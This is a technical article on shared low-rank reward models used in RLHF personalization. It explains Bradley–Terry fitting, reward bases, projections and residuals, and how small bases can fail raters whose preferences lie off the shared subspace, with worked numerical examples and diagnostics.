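# How Shared Low-Dimensional Reward Models Treat Raters with Minority Preferences

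## Fitting many raters' reward functions with a few shared components

A reward model is a program that scores the responses of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so that responses people prefer get higher scores. To build one, developers ask people to read pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. They then fit the reward model to agree with many thousands of these picks as closely as possible, and use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

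The usual reward model applies a single scoring rule to everyone, which works badly where people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while mixing the two answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time.

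Since 2024, several research groups have tried a compromise between one reward function for everyone and a separate one for each person. Each person gets their own reward function, but all of these functions combine the same few components, and only the weights differ between people. This approach takes little compute and needs little data from any one person. Its obvious weakness is that it can't fully represent someone whose preferences depend on a component missing from the shared set. The model gives that person the closest combination available without indicating that anything is missing, and how close it comes varies from person to person.

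### From comparisons to scores

A rater is a real or simulated person who supplies judgements, and a reward function is a rule that gives each response a score. Developers ask raters to compare responses rather than mark them out of ten, partly because people often cannot say why they like a response but can still choose between two.

To get from choices to scores, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x,y) for the score of a response. The model takes the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to be

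P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the chance that the rater picks y₁ is 50%. If y₁ leads by one point, the chance is about 73%; by two points, 88%; and by four points, 98%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The model also allows for some inconsistency, since a rater for whom y₁ leads by one point will still pick y₂ about one time in four.

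Fitting uses the formula to infer unknown scores from known choices, by looking for the reward function that makes those choices most probable. In practice, this means minimising a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)) summed over all comparisons, where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher, and it grows steadily as the rejected response outscores it by more.

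A reward function also has to score text that no rater has seen, so it works from an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. Texts with similar content and style tend to have similar embeddings. The simplest reward function multiplies each number in the embedding by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, a common size in this literature, the reward function is a list of 4,096 coefficients. These coefficients define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and responses whose embeddings lie further in that direction get higher scores.

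### One formula for many raters

Suppose now that there are many raters and that each has a reward function of their own. In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the shared model gives rater u the function

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here e(x,y) is the embedding, a column of d numbers, and the raised T turns it into a row so that it can be multiplied by V. V is a table of coefficients with d rows and K columns. Each column is a complete reward function, and together the columns form the reward basis, which all raters share. The weight vector w_u has K numbers, one for each basis function, and is the only part of the formula specific to rater u. K is the rank of the model. Eldagla and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 20 on real data, with an embedding size of 4,096.

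Multiplying the embedding by V gives K scores for the response, one from each basis function, and the weight vector then combines them into a single score. For example, if K = 2, one basis function might reward brevity and the other warmth. Ana might have weights of 1 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and Ben 0.2 for brevity and 1 for warmth.

| Response | Brevity | Warmth | Ana's score | Ben's score |
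|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two curt sentences | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B, a long and kindly letter | −1 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

For Ana, A leads by 2 points, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose it about 88% of the time. For Ben, A trails by 1.4 points, so the predicted rate is about 20%. The two basis functions score each response once for both raters, and Ana and Ben have opposite preferences because they weight those scores differently.

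The example uses the names "brevity" and "warmth" for convenience, but V and the weights are fitted together from raters' choices alone, without labels. If the weights can take any value, the choices don't even determine a unique pair of functions, since "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth" would fit equally well. Ana's weights would become 0.75 and 0.25, and every prediction would stay the same. Eldagla and colleagues state the general result that, for any invertible K-by-K matrix R, replacing V by VR and each w_u by R⁻¹w_u leaves every score unchanged. The data can determine the whole set of reward functions that the basis can produce, but not the individual columns. Descriptions of basis functions as tidy human styles therefore need some caution, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*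 (2026), where each function scores a distinct preference such as conciseness or formality.

### How the main designs fit the formula

The idea is older than chatbots. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, trace it to collaborative ranking, a method for predicting which items a customer will prefer from the choices of other customers. Picture a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each item, in which every cell holds that person's score for that item. Almost all the cells are empty. If the full table is the product of two thin ones, K numbers per person and K numbers per item, then a few observed choices can fill in the rest. With language models the "items" are all possible prompts and responses, far too many to list. So LoRe (the name is short for low-rank reward modeling) replaces the K numbers per item with K functions that can score any text. In the version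 that Bose and colleagues tested, these functions are linear in a frozen embedding, which is exactly the formula above. They require each rater's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, a restriction that shrinks the set of raters the model can describe. For a new rater they keep the basis fixed and fit only the weights. (Eldagla and colleagues later found a preprocessing error behind LoRe's published accuracies, which leaves the design itself untouched.)

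Two other groups reached the same formula at about the same time, and Barreto and colleagues say that all three propose the same architecture under different names. Their version, the reward-feature model, computes the K functions with a full neural network, which replaces the product e(x,y)ᵀV with a more general list of K scores, φ(x,y). The personal part stays linear, with r_u(x,y) = φ(x,y)ᵀw_u, so fitting a newcomer once φ is frozen is an ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima where the fitting could get stuck.

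Learning φ and the weights together is much harder because the two are multiplied together. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report that the result depends heavily on where the search starts. They therefore arrange the choices in a table of raters by response pairs, extract its main patterns with a singular value decomposition (which gives the best low-rank approximation of the table), and start the likelihood fitting from there. For a new rater, their system picks each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the rater's weights, and 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate them.

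PAL looks different at first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model of the psychologist Clyde Coombs, in which each person has a favourite spot in some space of possibilities and likes things less the further they lie from it. They make each rater's ideal point a weighted average of K prototype points, p₁ to p_K, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. Distance is not a linear function, so it is not obvious that this belongs to the same family. The algebra shows that it does. Let x_l and x_r now stand for the embeddings of the two responses, let the map into the space of possibilities be a matrix A, and write M for AᵀA, P for the matrix of prototypes, and w for the rater's weights. The difference between the two squared distances from the ideal point Pw is

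x_lᵀM x_l − x_rᵀM x_r − 2(x_l − x_r)ᵀM P w.

The term quadratic in w appears in both distances, so it cancels. This leaves a part that is the same for every rater and a part that is linear in the rater's weights, with −2MP as V. So this version of PAL is the shared formula plus one extra function, which has weight 1 for every rater. In a second version, each rater has a preferred direction that varies with the prompt. This version is linear in the weights without any cancellation, and Bose and colleagues point out that it is a special case of their own form.

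### Why designers keep the basis small

Each rater supplies very little data. The PRISM dataset, one of the richest of its kind, holds feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on live conversations with 21 language models. Yet when Bose and colleagues divided it up for their experiments, they had on average fewer than four training comparisons per rater, which is too few to estimate 4,096 coefficients. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that a separate reward model for each person would need thousands of comparisons per person.

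With an embedding of size 4,096, fitting a separate linear reward function for each of 1,000 raters means estimating about 4.1 million coefficients. Eight shared functions reduce this to 32,768 coefficients in V, which every rater's choices help to estimate, and 8,000 personal weights, eight for each rater. Chen and colleagues prove that in the linear case of PAL, the number of comparisons needed from each rater grows with K instead of with the embedding size. However, their theorem requires the number of raters to be at least on the order of the embedding size squared, which taken literally is nearly 17 million people in this example. Sharing functions surely does reduce the number of comparisons needed from each rater, but no preference dataset comes near meeting the theorem's conditions.

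Raising K recovers some of this. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features the model may in effect become a set of independent reward models, one per rater, each trained on too little data and none useful for a new rater. A small K forces the basis to capture what raters have in common, but it relies on the assumption, which Shenfeld and colleagues state explicitly, that people's preferences lie in a low-dimensional space. That may be close enough to true for most raters.

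### Projection and residual

The reward subspace contains every reward function that one can make by adding and subtracting multiples of the basis functions. With two basis functions, brevity and warmth, it is a plane in a space of many more dimensions. Ana's and Ben's reward functions are points on this plane. If a rater's true reward function is not a mixture of brevity and warmth, it is a point off the plane.

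The model's best approximation for that rater is the point on the table directly below, called the projection. It is the member of the reward subspace closest to the true reward function, as measured by the average squared difference in scores over typical responses. The vertical drop from the original point to the table is the residual, the part of the true reward function that the projection leaves out. An off-subspace rater is one whose residual is large.

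Suppose Carla gives brevity a weight of 1, citing sources a weight of 2, and warmth a weight of 0. Suppose also that all three qualities are on the same scale and, for now, that they vary independently across responses. Carla's projection is brevity alone, and her residual is twice the citation score. By Pythagoras, the squared length of her reward function is 1² + 2² = 5, and the residual accounts for 4 of the 5. If two responses are equally brief and equally warm but only one has sources, the model gives each a 50% chance of being her choice, even though she clearly prefers the one with sources.

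Qualities rarely vary independently, so the projection can change a rater's weights on the qualities it keeps as well as dropping the others. For example, responses with citations tend to be longer. If the correlation between citations and brevity is −0.25, part of Carla's liking for citations appears as a dislike of brevity, and her projected weight on brevity falls from 1 to 0.5. She still likes short answers as much as before, but the lower weight gives the closest approximation to her preferences that the model can make using only brevity and warmth.

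The fitted function is only roughly the projection, because the fitting procedure minimises the logistic penalty rather than squared differences and uses a finite number of choices. Some of what a rater cares about may also have no linear relationship to the embedding, in which case no choice of V would capture it, even with K as large as d.

### Few in number, or unusual in direction

Discussions of minority raters tend to conflate two conditions that need different remedies. A group may be a numerical minority, supplying a small share of the raters or comparisons. Or its members may be off-subspace, meaning that the shared components leave large residuals when fitted to their reward functions, whatever the group's size.

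Suppose 990 of 1,000 raters want brevity with a little warmth, and the other ten want only warmth. Warmth is one of the model's two basis functions, so the ten have a residual of zero despite being only 1% of raters. With enough comparisons to estimate their weights, the model can describe their preferences perfectly.

If a developer keeps that basis and recruits 1,000 new raters some years later, 600 of whom care mainly about sources, the majority will be off-subspace. Raters in a single population can also be off-subspace if 300 of them each have a strong concern that nobody else shares. A small basis cannot represent 300 separate concerns, so it may describe nearly a third of the raters badly even though they don't form a group in any ordinary sense.

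The two conditions often coincide, because a basis fitted to a population tends to capture what many of its members share. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) use the term "support rate" for how widely a rater's preferences are shared in the training population. They stress that nobody records it and that it need not follow demographic lines. For example, a rater from a large ethnic or religious group can have rare tastes in chatbot responses.

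A group's numerical weight in the fit depends on whether one counts raters or comparisons. Bose and colleagues average the penalty within each rater before adding raters together, so a person with five comparisons has as much weight in fitting the basis as a person with 500. Eldagla and colleagues pool all comparisons, so raters count in proportion to the data they supply. A group that makes up 10% of the raters but contributes 2% of the comparisons has 10% of the weight under the first method and 2% under the second.

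### What the fitted rewards decide

Developers use a fitted reward function to make decisions in the rater's place. Most often they train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Another method, best-of-n, takes less compute because it skips this training. The language model writes several responses, and the user sees the one with the top score. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidates per prompt. With either method, a rater's residual has no effect on the result. For example, two responses might be equally warm, with one a point higher on brevity and the other a point higher on citations. Carla's true function scores the better-sourced response higher, 2 to 1. Her projection, which has a weight of 0.5 on brevity and none on citations, selects the briefer one.

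In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes using a jury of fitted reward functions to choose a language model's responses. The model drafts a varied set of candidates, each juror's reward function ranks them all, and a voting rule such as instant-runoff picks the winner. As society's values change, the operator recruits new participants, asks each a small number of questions, and fits their weights over the same fixed basis, which takes far less work than starting again. The jury's makeup matters a good deal. In a test with simulated raters, a jury with 16th-century values and one with 21st-century values usually chose different responses to all three test questions, whichever of four voting rules Freedman used.

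As Freedman notes, a juror's ranking depends only on the proportions among the juror's weights, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it. This has an awkward result for a rater whose preferences lie mostly outside the shared subspace. If nine-tenths of what Carla cares about falls in the residual, her vote still counts in full, even though it reflects only the remaining tenth.

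Freedman also proves a bound on how far the jury can differ from the population it represents. The bound has three terms: the error in estimating each juror's weights, the error from seating a limited number of jurors, and the error from using jurors recruited some time ago. None of them measures the residual, because the proof represents each person by the weights that best approximate their true reward function within the span of the fixed basis. It therefore compares the jury with these approximations, not with people's true reward functions. All three terms could be zero and the jury could still vote against Carla on every question where sources matter. The simulated test could not reveal this problem either, because the six moral concerns that generated the raters' choices also served as the basis, so no rater had a residual.

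## Which disagreements a small basis keeps and which raters it misses

Carla's residual is large because the basis in her example consists of brevity and warmth. In practice, the fitting procedure, rather than a developer, selects the K functions that together best reproduce all the raters' choices, so whether citing sources gets into the basis depends on the other raters as well as on Carla. If the fit minimised squared error instead of the logistic penalty, a theorem from 1936 would determine exactly which functions the basis contains. That case is the easiest, so it comes first, followed by what changes for real reward models.

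### A sum of squares for each direction

Suppose a developer already knows every rater's true reward function and writes them in a table R, with one row of d coefficients per rater. Describing all the raters with K shared functions means replacing R with a table of rank K, in which every row is a mixture of the same K rows. The singular value decomposition shows how to do this with the least damage. It writes R as a sum of simple tables,

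R = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit vector in the space of reward functions, and each u is a unit vector with one entry per rater. The v's are at right angles to one another, as are the u's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ … measure the size of each term.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no table of rank K is closer to R than the sum of the first K terms, where closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences over all cells. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values, as the short proof in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (2023) shows. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) notes that the same K terms are best under the spectral norm, which measures the gap between two tables by the largest singular value of their difference.

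Pythagoras's theorem explains what the squared singular values measure. If v is a direction of length one, rater u's component along it is r_u·v. Projecting the rater onto K perpendicular directions keeps the squares of those K components and loses the rest of the rater's squared length. Summed over all raters, this gives

squared error = Σ_u |r_u|² − Σ_k Σ_u (r_u·v_k)².

The first term doesn't depend on the basis, so the best basis is the one that makes the second term largest. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, use the same identity to study principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data with a few directions. Each direction has a tally,

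T(v) = Σ_u (r_u·v)²,

and the tally of v_k is exactly σ_k². If n raters have a component of strength s along some direction and everyone else has none, the tally is n × s².

Because the strength of each rater's preference is squared, a rater with twice the strength counts four times as much. Squaring also removes the sign, so raters who like warmth and raters who dislike it add to the same total. Every rater therefore adds to the total for a disagreement that divides the whole population, but only a few add to the total for a value that the rest are indifferent to.

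### Ten raters out of a hundred

Take 100 raters and three qualities that vary independently, and by equal amounts, from response to response.

| Raters | Brevity | Warmth | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ninety raters want short answers and split evenly over whether warmth is good. The other ten care only about sources. The tally for brevity is 90 × 1² = 90, for warmth 90 × 0.5² = 22.5, and for sources 10 × 1² = 10. The singular value decomposition finds these same three directions, because the positive and negative coefficients for warmth cancel and the raters who care about sources care about nothing else.

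With K = 2, the basis keeps brevity and warmth. It reproduces the ninety raters' rows exactly and replaces the other ten with zeros. The three tallies add up to 122.5, and the basis keeps 112.5 of that, or 91.8% of the total squared size. A developer aiming to keep 90% would stop at two functions and see no sign that the ten raters had been lost.

Other common ways of choosing K also tend to miss the values of small groups. When Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of functions on PRISM, using simulated judgements and 40 answers per rater, the gains levelled off after six. The singular values of their data levelled off at about the same point, so they suggest using that bend to choose K. The bend is a reasonable guide to average performance, but a value held by a small group has a small singular value, so it will tend to fall beyond the bend, among directions that contain mostly noise.

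If the ninety raters stay as they are, sources displaces warmth in the basis once n × s² exceeds 22.5, where n is the number of raters who care about sources and s is the strength of their preference. That takes 23 raters with a strength of 1, or ten with a strength above 1.5. At a strength of 1, the threshold is 20% of the rater population.

The 20% threshold depends on how strongly the majority disagree among themselves. If the ninety felt half as strongly about warmth, with coefficients of plus and minus 0.25, the tally for warmth would be only 5.6, and six raters would be enough to displace it. The same ten people with the same values can therefore be well represented in one population and ignored in another. The ten also do worse if they disagree among themselves. If five cared only about sources and five only about humour, each value would have a tally of 5. Samadi and colleagues illustrate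 an extreme case, in which a single direction fits one group perfectly, while every direction, used alone, fits the other equally badly.

At a fixed rank, adding one direction to the basis removes another. With 23 raters who care about sources, the basis consists of brevity and sources, so the model treats the other ninety raters as if they had no opinion on warmth.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a more general result for recommender systems. They consider a majority and a minority who like separate sets of items, and assume that every singular value of the majority's part of the ratings table is larger than every singular value of the minority's. If the system drops terms whose singular values fall below a limit, and that limit lies between the two groups' values, it keeps all of the majority's part and none of the minority's, so the minority's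 estimated ratings are all zero. Strength matters, as in the example, because users can bring a minority item back by deliberately rating it higher if this pushes its singular value over the limit.

### What the logistic penalty changes

Real reward models learn from choices, and no developer has the table R. The most important difference between learning from choices and working from R is how the strength of a preference counts. A model with no function for sources gives each response a 50% chance of being a sources rater's choice, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, per comparison. Adding the missing function can't reduce the loss by more than that, however strongly the rater feels. For weak preferences, the reduction is about one-eighth of the squared score gap, so it grows with the square of the strength, as the tally does, but for strong preferences it levels off.

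The effect on the example can be calculated numerically, assuming plenty of comparisons and a standard normal distribution for the difference between two responses on each quality. Under the logistic penalty, sources still displaces warmth at about 23 raters, but ten raters would need a strength of nearly 1.9, up from 1.5 under squared error. Two raters with a strength of 3.4 could displace warmth under squared error, but no strength is enough under the logistic penalty. The logistic penalty therefore makes it harder for a few people with intense preferences to shape the basis, and the number of raters who share a preference matters most.

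"Numbers" here means comparisons in the pooled fit of Eldagla and colleagues and people in the fit of Bose and colleagues.

The neat solution also disappears when some cells are missing or count more than others. Xu, Yang and Wu (2025) study how to find the closest low-rank table in this case in *Weighted Low-rank Approximation via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Manifolds*. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best answer. Preference data always has missing cells, since nobody rates everything. Binary choices add a further difficulty, which Landgraf and Lee (2015) describe in *Dimensionality Reduction for Binary Data through the Projection of Natural Parameters*. The score that best explains a single yes-or-no answer is infinite, so without some penalty on large scores, a flexible model's scores grow without limit and it overfits. The tallies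 are still a good guide to which directions are worth including, but a real fit may settle on a worse basis, depending on where the search starts.

Shenfeld and colleagues start their basis from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which ranks patterns of disagreement by how much squared error each one removes, so this ranking directly influences their result. Every entry in the table is 0 or 1, so a rater's strong feelings can show up only as more consistent choices, not as larger numbers.

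### From residual to accuracy

A residual is a length, but researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons where the model correctly predicts the rater's choice. A simple formula relates the two if the rater always chooses the response with the higher true score and differences between embeddings are equally likely to point in any direction.

Let r be the rater's true reward vector, r̂ the fitted one, and Δ the difference between the embeddings of two responses. The rater prefers the first response if Δ·r is positive, and the model predicts this if Δ·r̂ is positive. Only the projection of Δ onto the plane containing r and r̂ affects either sign, and this projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane.

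Now draw two lines through the centre of the circle, one at right angles to r and the other at right angles to r̂. Each line separates the differences that favour the first response from those that favour the second, according to the rater and the model respectively. If the angle between r and r̂ is θ, the angle between the two lines is also θ. The rater and the model disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which take up 2θ of the full 2π. The error rate is therefore θ/π, as *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022) also derives for linear classification rules in general. With c for the cosine of the angle,

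pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(c)/π.

When r̂ is the projection of r, c² is the share of the rater's squared length that the basis keeps.

| Share of squared length lost | c | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 96.8% |
| 10% | 0.949 | 89.8% |
| 20% | 0.894 | 85.2% |
| 50% | 0.707 | 75.0% |
| 80% | 0.447 | 64.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 50.0% |

Even losing the first 1% of squared length raises the error by more than three percentage points, because the error depends on the angle, and the angle grows with the square root of the share lost. The 80% row corresponds to Carla when the three qualities vary independently.

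In the 100-rater example, accuracy is 100% for the ninety and 50% for the ten, since the model does no better than chance on the ten's preferences. Average accuracy is still 95%. When 23 raters care about sources and the model drops warmth, accuracy falls to 85.2% for the ninety and rises to 100% for the 23. A fit that maximised average accuracy would favour the smaller group even less than squared error does, because it would drop warmth only when at least 27 raters cared about sources.

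Most raters with unusual preferences share something with the majority. Suppose the ten had the reward vector (1, 0, 0.5), so that they wanted brevity like everyone else but also gave some weight to sources. The tally for brevity rises to 100, and the first direction tilts slightly towards sources because the ten like both. Landgraf and Lee note that these directions are the eigenvectors of RᵀR, which makes the tilt easy to compute. The first direction becomes roughly (0.999, 0, 0.051). The ten then have c = 0.916 and an accuracy of about 87%, while the tilt lowers the accuracy for the ninety by about 1.5 percentage points.

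The model predicts the ten raters' choices with 87% accuracy, and all its errors fall in comparisons where their liking for sources, the value that sets them apart, decides the choice. If the briefer response also has the better sources, the true and fitted rewards agree. They can disagree only when one response is briefer and the other is better sourced. In about 15% of all comparisons, there is such a conflict and the rater's liking for sources is strong enough to decide it. The model gets 89% of those wrong.

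Both assumptions behind the formula are simplifications. Real raters are inconsistent, which lowers the ceiling below 100%, and real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If embedding differences are normally distributed, the formula still holds with c as the correlation between true and fitted score gaps. When responses in the test set rarely differ in their sources, that correlation will be high, and leaving out a rater's preference about sources will barely affect the measured accuracy.

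Accuracy also doesn't show how much each error matters. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that, in the Bradley–Terry model, the link between pairwise error and squared error in the reward weakens exponentially as the largest possible reward grows. A low pairwise error therefore doesn't guarantee that responses chosen with the fitted reward will be nearly as good as the best available.

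### Opposite tastes and the sign of the weights

With signed weights, a group that wants the exact reverse of what the majority wants is among the easiest to accommodate. Suppose a rater has the reward vector (−1, 0, 0) and so prefers long answers. The basis already contains brevity, and a weight of −1 on it gives a residual of zero. This works even for a single rater, because the majority's preferences have already put brevity in the basis. The ten sources raters don't oppose anyone, but the majority's preferences don't supply the function they need.

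A basis that contains only brevity can't represent a rater who prefers long answers unless weights can be negative. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with 60 simulated raters, who disagreed about which response was better on 37% of the distinct response pairs. With one basis function, LoRe's non-negative weights gave an accuracy of 50.9%, little better than chance, while signed weights gave 89.0%. LoRe reached 88.8% with a second function, because non-negative weights on a function and its negative can represent the same preferences as a signed weight on one function. The high accuracy with one signed function suggests that most of the simulated disagreement was along a single dimension, so the experiment was a good test of whether weights need signs, but not of how well the models represent a rater whose values nobody else shares.

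However, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, observe that a one-dimensional model, such as one signed function, can produce only two rankings of the items, the popular ranking and its reverse. Complete reversal also seems rare among real raters. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one signed function to 200 real raters five times, only 13 of the 1,000 fitted weights were negative.

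If weights must be non-negative, it takes at least K + 1 functions to reach everything that signed weights can reach with K independent functions. In a plane, where K = 2, three functions pointing 120 degrees apart are enough.

LoRe and PAL also require each rater's weights to sum to one. Each rater's personal part is then a weighted average of the basis functions, so it must lie within their convex hull, which is a line segment for two functions and a triangle for three.

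Suppose, for example, that the two basis functions are (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0), the vectors of the two kinds of majority rater. The segment between them contains both kinds and any milder opinion on warmth. A new rater with the vector (1, 1, 0) likes warmth more than anyone in the training population. Signed weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would describe this rater perfectly, but the closest point on the segment is the end at (1, 0.5, 0), which gives an accuracy of 89.8%. For a new rater with the vector (−1, 0, 0), the closest point is (1, 0, 0), and the model is wrong every time.

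The restriction also changes the fit for the ten raters who care only about sources. With free weights, the best fit sets their weights to zero, so the model's predictions for them are visibly uninformative. Under the restriction, the weights must sum to one, so they can't all be zero. The closest point on the segment is again (1, 0, 0), and the model confidently predicts that these raters want short answers. Its accuracy for them is 50% either way, but a language model trained on the restricted fit would give them the majority's preferred style.

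The restriction removes most of the ambiguity about which functions make up the basis, and it leaves less room to fit noise when a rater has very few comparisons. Training can also place the basis functions far enough apart that their hull contains the preferences of the raters in the training data. The restriction mainly disadvantages raters added later, whose preferences may lie outside the hull after it has been fixed.

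### Principal components of response pairs

A related method applies principal component analysis directly to preference data and does not require rater identities. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the result a decomposed reward model in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They compute the principal components of about 550,000 of these difference vectors and treat each component as a reward function. To adapt to a new user, they measure how well each component alone predicts a few of that user's choices. Components with a lower logistic loss get a larger weight, and the weights are positive and sum to one.

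These components come from the sum Σ(z·v)², taken over comparisons rather than raters. It measures how much the two responses in a pair tend to differ along v, not how many people care about the difference. A value held by a small group can therefore get an earlier component than one everyone holds, if responses vary more in that respect. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z and leaves the sum unchanged, so the components don't depend on raters' choices at all unless the average of z is subtracted first.

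Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical link between principal components and preference learning. They approximate 1 − σ(w·z) by ½ + c(w·z), where c is a constant, and assume that z averages zero. With a penalty λ on the length of w, the best reward direction must satisfy Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of z, so w is one of the principal components. But c equals −¼, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. Assuming that z averages zero removes the information a logistic fit would use to tell which way people lean. They describe the relationship as approximate, but their argument gives no reason to expect the leading components to be preferences.

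The experiments are more persuasive. They used five criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour, with five example comparisons for each. With a small reward model, average accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single reward function to 90.0% for 100 principal components. A hundred random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger reward model, accuracy was 84.4% for the single function, 87.5% for the better of two random sets and 93.1% for the components. Principal components therefore seem to be good building blocks, whatever the reason. But the "users" in these tests were criteria, not people, so the results don't show how well the method serves raters with unusual combinations of values.

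Luo and colleagues found that the first component had the highest overall accuracy on two benchmarks, but they didn't count how many raters agreed with it. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) nevertheless describes this component as aligning with the majority preference.

### Four causes of a badly predicted rater

A model may predict a rater's choices badly because the rank is too low, the rater supplied too little data, the weights are too restricted, or the embedding doesn't contain what the rater cares about. A developer can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone, but can test for each.

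One can test whether the rank is too low by refitting the model with more basis functions and measuring this rater's accuracy on unseen comparisons. In the 100-rater example, adding a third function raises the ten raters' accuracy from 50% to 100%. Average accuracy across all raters can hide such a gain. If only one rater in a hundred cared about sources, the average would rise by just half a percentage point. Eldagla and colleagues found about the same average accuracy on real raters at every rank they tried from 1 to 20, which rules out large gains for many raters but not for a few.

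Collecting more comparisons from the rater and refitting the weights on the same basis tests for a shortage of data. If accuracy keeps climbing, the rater had too little data. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a larger basis needs more data per rater, so raising the rank alone may show no benefit even when the rank was too low. To check what the existing data could reveal, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in PRISM's embeddings and confirmed that their fit could recover them from the same number of comparisons. This shows the data suffices for preferences of the planted kind and strength, though weaker ones might still be missed.

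Restricted weights are the easiest cause to test for. The test refits the weights on the same basis and data, but allows them any sign and size. Accuracy well below 50% under the original restriction strongly suggests this cause, provided there are enough comparisons to rule out chance. Reversing the sign of the weights would make most of the predictions correct, but the restriction prevents it.

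To test whether the embedding contains the value, one can fit a reward function on all d of its numbers, without the shared basis, using many comparisons from this rater or from several raters with the same value. If this succeeds where the shared model failed, the embedding contains the value. If it also fails, the value may be missing from the embedding or may not be linearly related to it. The rater may also be inconsistent, which asking some of the same questions twice would reveal.

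A more direct check is to write pairs of responses that differ only in the value concerned and test whether a linear function of the embedding can distinguish the two responses in new pairs. The pairs need to come from more than one source, because the direction found can depend on who wrote them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write such pairs from identical prompts for six concepts. For creativity, the directions obtained from the two models' pairs had a cosine of 0.95. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, so the directions had little in common and were slightly opposed, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection.

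## When unusual values look like noise

Asking Carla the same questions twice would show that she answers consistently. But few preference datasets repeat questions, and without repeats, a consistent rater whose main value is missing from the basis can look just like a rater who is partly guessing. Most fitting methods treat both as guessing. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference function. A shared model has K functions instead of one, but it still treats whatever they leave out as noise.

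### How an omitted value flattens predictions

For any two responses, the gap between Carla's true scores is the sum of m, the part that the basis can express, and ε, the part that it omits. In some comparisons, one response leads by a point on brevity, so m = 1. Carla nearly always picks the briefer response when it also has the better sources, but she often picks the longer one when its sources are better. The model's prediction depends only on m, so it must give all these comparisons the same probability. The best single prediction is the average of σ(1 + ε) across them, which is closer to 50% than σ(1) is.

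If ε is independent of m and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, a simple formula gives the average to a good approximation. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by replacing the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero and Φ(λz) has a slope of λ/√(2π), so the two match when λ = √(π/8), or about 0.63. Now Φ(λ(m + ε)) is the chance that a standard normal variable Z falls below λ(m + ε), which is the same as the chance that Z − λε falls below λm. Since Z − λε is normal with variance 1 + λ²s², the average over ε is Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²s²)). Changing Φ back into a logistic function gives

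average of σ(m + ε) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

The fitted coefficients are therefore the true ones divided by √(1 + πs²/8).

| s | Share of each coefficient that remains | Predicted choice rate, one-point lead | Two-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 84% |
| 2 | 62% | 65% | 78% |
| 3 | 47% | 62% | 72% |
| 5 | 30% | 58% | 65% |

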